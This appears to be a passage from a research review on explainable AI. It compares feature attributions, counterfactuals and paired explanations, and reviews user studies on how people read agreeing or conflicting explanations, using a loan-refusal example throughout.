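*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) shows that switching methods is not enough in general. The paper calls an explanation informative if it rules out some behaviour on other inputs that the prediction alone had left open. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for trees of limited depth. Gradients are uninformative for smooth functions in general but informative if the slope is bounded and can't change too fast. Where these methods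 are uninformative, explaining more inputs does not make them informative, as long as the number of inputs is finite.

Counterfactuals have a similar limit. If the provider guarantees that a counterfactual is the closest input with a different outcome, the recipient learns that every closer input has the original outcome. Practical search methods don't guarantee this, so the recipient learns about only one point. These results count only what the recipient can conclude with certainty, not evidence that makes some behaviour more likely. Günther and colleagues leave such evidence to future work and suggest giving people information about the model's complexity along with the explanation.

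The easiest premise to reject is that people want to know how the output responds to nearby changes, because not everyone does. The procedure from Wells Fargo, for example, uses baseline Shapley values to divide the difference between an applicant and a reference profile, and they do this correctly. The theorem doesn't count against that use, but it does count against telling the applicant that a feature with a large score is the one to change.

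### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question and then running the model on the inputs whose outputs would answer it. To find out whether clearing the debt would be enough, the bank can change that entry in the refused applicant's file and run the model once. The output is still 1, so clearing the debt would not be enough.

Questions about a range of values take more runs. Suppose we want to know whether a feature ever changes the output by at least ε within a distance δ. If the output can't change faster than some rate L, any change that large must spread over part of the range, so random samples will eventually find it. For one feature, n runs detect it with probability at least

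1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, where q = 2ε / (Lδ).

If q is 0.1, 22 runs give a 90% chance of detection, and the test produces no false positives. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features that change together. In an example with ten watermark pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues needed about 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90%.

This approach seems right whenever the question is clear and the person asking can run the model, which a bank can do but an applicant usually can't. The altered inputs can also fall outside the distribution of the training data. The answer is then still accurate about the model, but it may describe an applicant who could never exist.

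### Choosing one method

Anyone who must give a single explanation can choose the method whose neighbourhood fits their question. Han and colleagues recommend gradients or SmoothGrad for continuous features, and LIME, KernelSHAP or one-at-a-time removal for yes-or-no features. They reason that if the original model is linear, a method should recover it exactly. This test rules out some poor choices, but it would not decide between one-at-a-time removal and KernelSHAP for the loan model. That choice depends on the applicant's question, since of the two, only removal shows what fixing one problem would do.

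### Training models so that methods agree

A developer can instead change the model. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks on three tabular datasets, adding a penalty for disagreement between two explanation methods. A weight λ between 0 and 1 sets how much this penalty counts compared with prediction errors.

With the penalty applied to gradients and integrated gradients, pairwise rank agreement between these two methods rose from 87% to 96% on new data from a housing dataset. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not used in training, rose from 56% to 79%. Accuracy fell as λ rose, but stayed above that of a linear model on all three datasets. On one of them, it fell by less than two percentage points.

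Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest that the penalty may make the network more linear, since an easy way to make the two methods match is to keep the gradient constant between the baseline and the input. This would be a benefit, because a more linear model would be easier to explain. But the method doesn't help with a model that is already in use, and they acknowledge that agreement alone does not make a model more interpretable. A developer who trains for agreement also can't cite it as independent evidence that the explanations are right.

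### Treating disagreement as information

*XALIGN* (2026), which describes a tool for comparing explanations, treats agreement between methods as a practical sign that an explanation is robust, and disagreement as a sign that an analyst should look more closely. Sarpong and Commey are more cautious, arguing that disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share the same baseline, treatment of missing features and other settings. They suggest checking that both methods explain the same output with the same features, comparing their settings, and then measuring the sampling error. This error can be large for LIME, whose scores in Patel's experiments were 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP's across repeated runs.

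These checks are sensible, but the principle behind them is too strict. If two methods differ in one known way, their disagreement can reveal something about the model. One-at-a-time removal and Shapley values with the same baseline always match when features don't interact, so a difference larger than sampling error means that some features do. Under the bank's real rule, removal gives each of the first applicant's two problems a score of 0, and Shapley values give each 1/2. If the bank refused only people with both problems, removal would give each a score of 1, and the Shapley values would still be 1/2. Comparing the two methods therefore distinguishes two rules that produce the same Shapley values.

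Agreement between methods shows that a result does not depend on whatever differs between them, which is weak evidence if they are similar. Gradients and SmoothGrad agreed consistently on the risk-score data, which is unsurprising because SmoothGrad averages gradients at nearby points. Methods can also share a mistake, for instance if they all remove features in a way that produces out-of-distribution inputs.

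### Choosing the most flattering explanation

If several defensible methods give different answers, the provider of an explanation can run them all and publish the answer it likes best. A bank could choose a baseline that makes a sensitive feature look unimportant and still report only correct numbers. It could also choose between models. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* describes a case in which an applicant's sex is among the top three features for one model but not for another that makes the same prediction. Günther and colleagues cite work showing that developers can exploit disagreement to build models that always come with "harmless" explanations.

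A reader who sees only the published explanation cannot detect this. Sarpong and Commey's ten-item checklist would have providers report the baseline, the treatment of missing features and other settings, so that an auditor with access to the model could repeat the calculation. The checklist would not show how many alternatives the provider tried first. A regulator could limit the provider's freedom to choose among explanations by fixing the question and the method before the provider sees any results.

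## The case for giving users several explanations

Someone who sees only one explanation can't easily tell what it leaves out, so an obvious remedy is to show them more than one. Sun makes this case for language models, on the grounds that highlighted words, written reasons and chains of thought give complementary views of a model and have different weaknesses. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

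1. Each explanation answers one question about the model.
2. Readers use it to answer other questions as well, and often get them wrong.
3. A second explanation that answers those other questions prevents the mistakes.
4. Readers can take in both.

The impossibility theorem for feature attribution supports the first step, and the experiments on over-interpretation support the second. But only experiments with readers can show whether a second explanation would correct their mistakes. Readers could ignore it, misread it too, or pick out the parts that suit them.

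Another argument for giving users several explanations is that two methods are more likely to be right if they agree. This conflicts with the argument above, because two explanations can confirm each other only if they answer the same question, and then the second fills no gap.

### Pairing explanations by what they leave out

In *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) turn the idea of filling gaps into a design procedure. They reject two simpler remedies. A disclaimer could list everything an explanation doesn't show, but it would be very long and still leave readers without the answers. An interactive tool lets people explore the model themselves, but they may never find what they need.

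One proposed way to choose a second explanation is to write down what the first states and leaves open, then pick one that covers the gap readers are most likely to fill wrongly. The second explanation should add something new, perhaps a broader or more detailed view, and repeat little, but share enough context with the first for readers to connect the two.

| Pair | Judgement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
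| Counterfactual and feature attribution | Complementary | One gives a change that would alter the outcome, the other each feature's contribution |
| Feature attribution and data distributions | Complementary | The distributions show whether this person's values are unusual |
| Counterfactual and decision rules | Redundant | Both say which feature values lead to which outcome |
| Counterfactual and global feature importance | Incoherent | One concerns a single case, the other the whole model |

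They illustrate the top pair with a model that predicts heart attacks. If cholesterol has the highest score, a patient may conclude that lowering it would be enough. A counterfactual corrects this by recommending lower blood pressure together with more exercise. But the counterfactual alone could suggest that blood pressure and exercise matter most, which the scores correct.

Xuan and colleagues also define the information that explanation Y adds to explanation X:

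IG(Y, X) = H(Y) − I(X; Y).

H(Y) is the amount of intelligible information in Y, and I(X; Y) is the amount that X and Y share, which should be small but not zero. The researchers suggest estimating H from measures such as an explanation's length and the number of features or new concepts in it, so the formula mainly helps designers organise their own judgement. It also rewards any new information, including facts that no reader would have got wrong. The researchers have not yet tested the framework on users, but they plan to compare complementary pairs with simple disclaimers.

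### The pair applied to the loan model

Suppose the bank gives the refused applicant both the baseline Shapley values (1/2, 1/2 and 0) and the counterfactual (fix both problems). The counterfactual stops the applicant from thinking that clearing the debt would get them halfway to a loan.

The scores also provide information that the counterfactual lacks. Suppose a different rule refused everyone with high debt, but refused people with late payments only if they also had the postcode flag. Removing both the late payments and the high debt would still get this applicant a loan, and no single change would, so the bank could send the same counterfactual. But the Shapley values would be 1/6 for late payments, 2/3 for high debt and 1/6 for the postcode flag. An auditor who saw only the counterfactual could not tell that the postcode played a part.

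But a reader given the pair may still think that the bank refuses only people who have both problems. The Shapley values can't correct this because they are the same whether a refusal requires both problems or just one. A careful reader could work out the truth from the counterfactual, which would include only one change if a refusal required both problems. It would be easier for the bank to add "either problem alone would have led to a refusal", which it can check by running the model twice.

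### Does a pair beat the best single explanation?

To show that people need both explanations in a pair, an experiment has to find that the pair works better than the stronger one alone, not just better than the weaker one or no explanation.

*Relevant Irrelevance* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2024) paired counterfactuals with "alterfactuals", which show how much an input can change without affecting the decision. An example is "No matter what your gender is, the decision would not change." An alterfactual changes the irrelevant features as much as possible while keeping the same output and the same distance from the model's decision boundary, where the output would switch.

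The condition about distance matters because a feature can be relevant even if changing it alone leaves the decision the same. Under the alternative loan rule above, the applicant would still be refused without the postcode flag, but would be closer to approval, because clearing the debt alone would then be enough. Under the bank's real rule, the applicant needs two changes with or without the flag, so an alterfactual can correctly present the flag as irrelevant.

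The researchers trained a network to tell ankle boots from sneakers and asked 131 young adults to predict its answers for eight pictures, half of which the network got wrong. People who saw both counterfactuals and alterfactuals did better than people who saw no explanations (by 0.97 standard deviations) or only counterfactuals (by 0.69), but not significantly better than people who saw only alterfactuals. The effect sizes imply that this last difference was about 0.18 standard deviations, which is too small to detect reliably with groups of about 33. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the alterfactuals rather than the combination.

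Even that benefit may be inflated, because people could see the alterfactual while they made their predictions. An alterfactual is a picture that the network puts in the same class as the original, so it may have given away the answer. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they judged which features the network used or in how satisfied they were.

In *EXMOS*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) gave 70 healthcare workers and trainees 15 minutes to improve a diabetes model by editing its training data. One group saw a dashboard about the data, including its distributions and quality problems. Another saw a dashboard about the model, with SHAP feature importance and decision rules. A third group saw both dashboards and produced significantly more accurate models than either of the other groups. Sixteen of its 18 members improved on the original model.

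This group also reported a significantly higher workload and spent longer on the dashboard, which Bhattacharya and colleagues take as a sign that the combination can overwhelm people at first. The group did no better on questions about how the system worked and did not trust the system more. The researchers infer that the extra load did not harm understanding, but with only 18 people, the study could have missed a moderate drop.

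Overload may also have affected who stayed in the study. The researchers recruited 92 people and excluded 22 who did not finish the tasks or the questions, which left groups of 25, 27 and 18. If the groups were roughly equal at the start, the one with the full dashboard lost about 13 of its 31 members and the others lost about five each. Those who remained may have been unusually able or motivated. In separate interviews, some participants asked for a short summary with the details available afterwards.

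### When two explanations conflict

Readers often can't make use of a second explanation that contradicts the first. Gong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection*, asked 213 people to judge claims about COVID-19. A language model wrote a "content" explanation about each claim's wording and a "social" explanation about the speaker's record and the setting. Participants saw no overall verdict from the AI.

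| Explanations shown | Accuracy | Usefulness rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | – |
| Content only | 73.1% | 4.39 |
| Social only | 70.6% | 4.55 |
| Both, in agreement | 85.1% | 5.74 |
| Both, in conflict | 60.6% | 4.84 |

Pairs of explanations that agreed clearly beat either explanation alone. But a system that always shows both will sometimes show pairs that conflict. If half the pairs agreed, as in the set of claims the researchers drew from, accuracy would average 72.8%, almost the same as with content explanations alone. The comparison is rough because different people saw each version, but it suggests that always showing both would improve accuracy very little.

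Part of the gap between the two kinds of pair comes from the explanations themselves. Every claim was either true or false, so one explanation in each conflicting pair had to support the wrong answer. People judged claims less accurately with conflicting pairs but rated them as significantly more useful than either explanation alone, so a designer who relied on ratings would choose the wrong display.

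In a second study, 231 people saw the two explanations one after the other. Their accuracy was 69–78% when the explanations agreed and 22–35% when they conflicted, depending on the topic and the order. People without explanations scored 48–56%, so conflicting explanations seem to have been worse than none.

### What agreement is worth

Suppose two explanation methods each pick the main reason for a decision from two candidates, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, a reason that both pick is right 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 94% of the time. If the second method always repeats the first, the figure stays at 80%. If the second repeats the first method's answer half the time and is otherwise independent, the figure is 86%.

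A user sees the same agreement in all three cases. Since explanation methods often share assumptions, the lower figures may be more realistic.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to agreement between a model's answers when that agreement is unrelated to the model's accuracy. They asked 240 people whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1. Some people saw only the model's overall answer. Others also saw its separate answers based on the photographs alone and on the specifications alone. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate answers agreed.

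| Separate answers | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed, hidden | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Agreed, shown | 80.0% | 25.0% |
| Disagreed, hidden | 68.8% | 46.2% |
| Disagreed, shown | 69.4% | 46.7% |

When people could see that the answers agreed, they accepted more advice, both correct and incorrect. Seeing the answers disagree changed almost nothing. Seeing agreement still raised accuracy by 3.8 percentage points, because the AI was right more often than not. Written explanations also raised accuracy, but they didn't help people catch errors either. People who saw both the separate answers and the explanations were right 66.9% of the time, but they would have been right 75% of the time if they had followed all the advice.

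In a real system, agreement may well be a sign of accuracy, and these participants got no feedback to show them that it wasn't one here. They wrongly assumed that the agreement was informative, when both answers came from the same model, which could have made the same error twice. Mishra and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people treated agreement between dependent sources as independent confirmation, even after the researchers told them that only independent support should count.

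Panels of AI advisers have similar effects. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, found that small panels made people more accurate than a single AI did, but larger panels brought no further gain. People relied too much on the panel when its members strongly agreed. A single dissenter reduced the pressure to conform, but wide disagreement confused people.

### Explanations that argue against the model

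If agreement makes people too trusting, a designer can deliberately show them conflicting explanations. In *Dissenting Explanations*, Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) asked 178 people to decide whether each of 20 hotel reviews was genuine. Everyone received the same advice from a model, which was wrong for eight reviews. One group also saw highlighted words that supported the advice. Another group saw those words plus a second model's opposite answer and the words that supported it.

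The group shown the dissenting explanation accepted significantly less of the wrong advice, but overall accuracy did not differ significantly. Highlighting words for and against a single model's prediction worked less well, so seeing opposing evidence doesn't fully explain the benefit.

However, the advice was right 60% of the time, so if accuracy stayed exactly the same, people's acceptance of right advice must have fallen by two percentage points for every three points that their acceptance of wrong advice fell. This group also trusted the advice least. A few people said they simply followed the side with more highlighting. Reingold and colleagues limit their conclusions to this one task.

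The value of a second model's disagreement depends on its source. The researchers also trained second models on the same reviews and counted how often they disagreed with the original, which had made 38 errors on 320 test reviews. With ordinary training, a second model disagreed on 8.7% of the reviews and corrected 40.1% of the original's errors. These figures imply that the original was wrong about 55% of the time when the second model disagreed, compared with 12% overall, so disagreement is a useful warning.

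The researchers then trained second models to disagree more often. At the strongest setting, these models disagreed with the original on 16.6% of the reviews, but the original was wrong in only about 26% of those cases. A user who rejected the advice at every disagreement would reject correct advice more often than wrong advice. Reingold and colleagues could also retrain a model until it disagreed on a particular review, which worked for about 80% of the test set. If a designer can produce a disagreement on demand, the user can infer very little from it about whether the advice is wrong.

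*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested showing the case against an AI's advice only to people who seemed likely to need it. Laypeople with degrees answered school science questions, and doctors recruited online chose between diagnoses. The researchers discarded data from anyone in the doctor group who scored close to chance, since they might have lied about their qualifications. The main experiments used a simulated AI that was right 64% or 71% of the time, depending on the version. After each of 30 problems, users learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

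Trust affected how the doctors used the advice. They accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was not.

Srinivasan and Thomason showed one group counter-explanations, which gave a reason or two why the AI's advice might be wrong, only when a user's trust was above 8. When trust was high and the user's initial answer differed from the AI's, overreliance was 10–23% lower in this group than in the group without counter-explanations, and accuracy was 8–20% higher. Showing counter-explanations every time helped less. When the AI was overconfident, high-trust users did worse with constant counter-explanations than with none, perhaps because people stop reading a warning they see every time.

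The counter-explanations may have helped partly by slowing people down. On the science questions, making high-trust users wait ten seconds before answering also reduced overreliance and improved accuracy, though the wait gave them no information. The counter-explanations didn't reflect any real reasoning behind the advice, because the advice was chosen at random and GPT-4o wrote the explanations to go with it.

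A bank would find this approach hard to copy. Loan officers would have to report their trust after every case, because the researchers could not estimate it well enough from people's behaviour. The officers would also have to wait months or years to learn whether the advice was right.

### Letting people check the evidence

Users can sometimes check an answer against its sources instead of comparing explanations. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people assessed a language model's verdicts on eight factual claims. Each verdict came with a certainty score and two source documents that people could open. Depending on their group, they also saw reasons for the verdict, reasons for the model's uncertainty, or no explanation. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

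People rated the documents as the most useful source regardless of whether the verdict was right, the model was certain, or they had an explanation. They used the documents less when they had a written explanation, but turned to them when the explanation seemed flawed or incomplete. The more people trusted the system, the more they tended to rely on explanations rather than the documents. If that pattern holds elsewhere, the users most at risk of accepting a wrong answer are also the least likely to check it.

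The study doesn't show how much access to the documents improves decisions, because every participant could open them. In a pilot study, participants who had to judge the claims themselves, with no time limit, often read the documents and paid little attention to the AI, which may be what people do when checking is easy. The researchers changed the task to prevent this, but reading the documents is a sensible way to judge a claim.

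Evidence can also reveal errors that no set of explanations will. If the bank's records wrongly list late payments, the Shapley values and the counterfactual will both repeat the mistake, because neither method checks the records. A loan officer who opens the payment history can spot it.

### When one explanation serves people better

One tested answer is better when the user has one clear question and someone can run the model to answer it. An applicant who asks only whether clearing the debt would be enough needs to be told that it wouldn't. Adding Shapley values would make the answer longer and give the applicant more to misinterpret.

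Giving users one explanation is also safer when a second is likely to conflict with it and nobody can tell them what the conflict means. Some of Gong and colleagues' participants compared conflicting explanations carefully and changed their minds. Others said they used them to confirm what they already believed, and one ended up undecided, writing "I still don't really know." The researchers did not find strong evidence that conflicting pairs made people stick to their initial answers more than other explanations did. Conflicting explanations may therefore lead people to read selectively, but there is better evidence that they confuse people.

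Hiding the second explanation behind a button would reduce the effort, as the healthcare workers suggested, but many people would never press it. In an earlier study that Warren and colleagues describe, people opened at least one of a language model's sources only 22–28% of the time. If a misreading is common and harmful, the explanation that corrects it should be visible from the start.

The case for giving a pair of explanations is strongest when the user has two questions. A refused applicant may want to know both whether the postcode counted and what to change, and no single format in the loan example answers both. To test the pair, the bank could give some applicants the scores, some the counterfactual, some both, and some the better of the two with a one-sentence disclaimer. It would then ask all of them to predict what the model would do with other applications, including some cases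 that their explanation doesn't settle. If one explanation with a disclaimer works as well as the pair, the bank should use it, because it takes less time to read.
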